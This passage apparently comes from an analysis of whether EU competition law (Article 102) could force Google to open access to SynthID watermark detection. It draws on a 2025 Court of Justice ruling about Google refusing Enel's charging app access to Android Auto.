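A complaint about SynthID would more likely fall under Article 102, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. The complainant would first have to show that Google was dominant in a relevant market, which is difficult while good free watermarks exist. If it could, a 2025 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice would help. Google had refused to make Android Auto, its software for car dashboards, work with an electric-car charging app from the energy company Enel. The court held that such a refusal can be an abuse when a dominant company built its platform for others to use, even if the app could survive without the platform. Google might have a defence if opening access would endanger the platform's security, and it would surely argue this about watermark detectors.

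Enel asked Google for access in 2018, more than six years before the judgment. A large energy company could afford that wait, but a start-up whose customers wanted a recognised watermark would probably have run out of money first.
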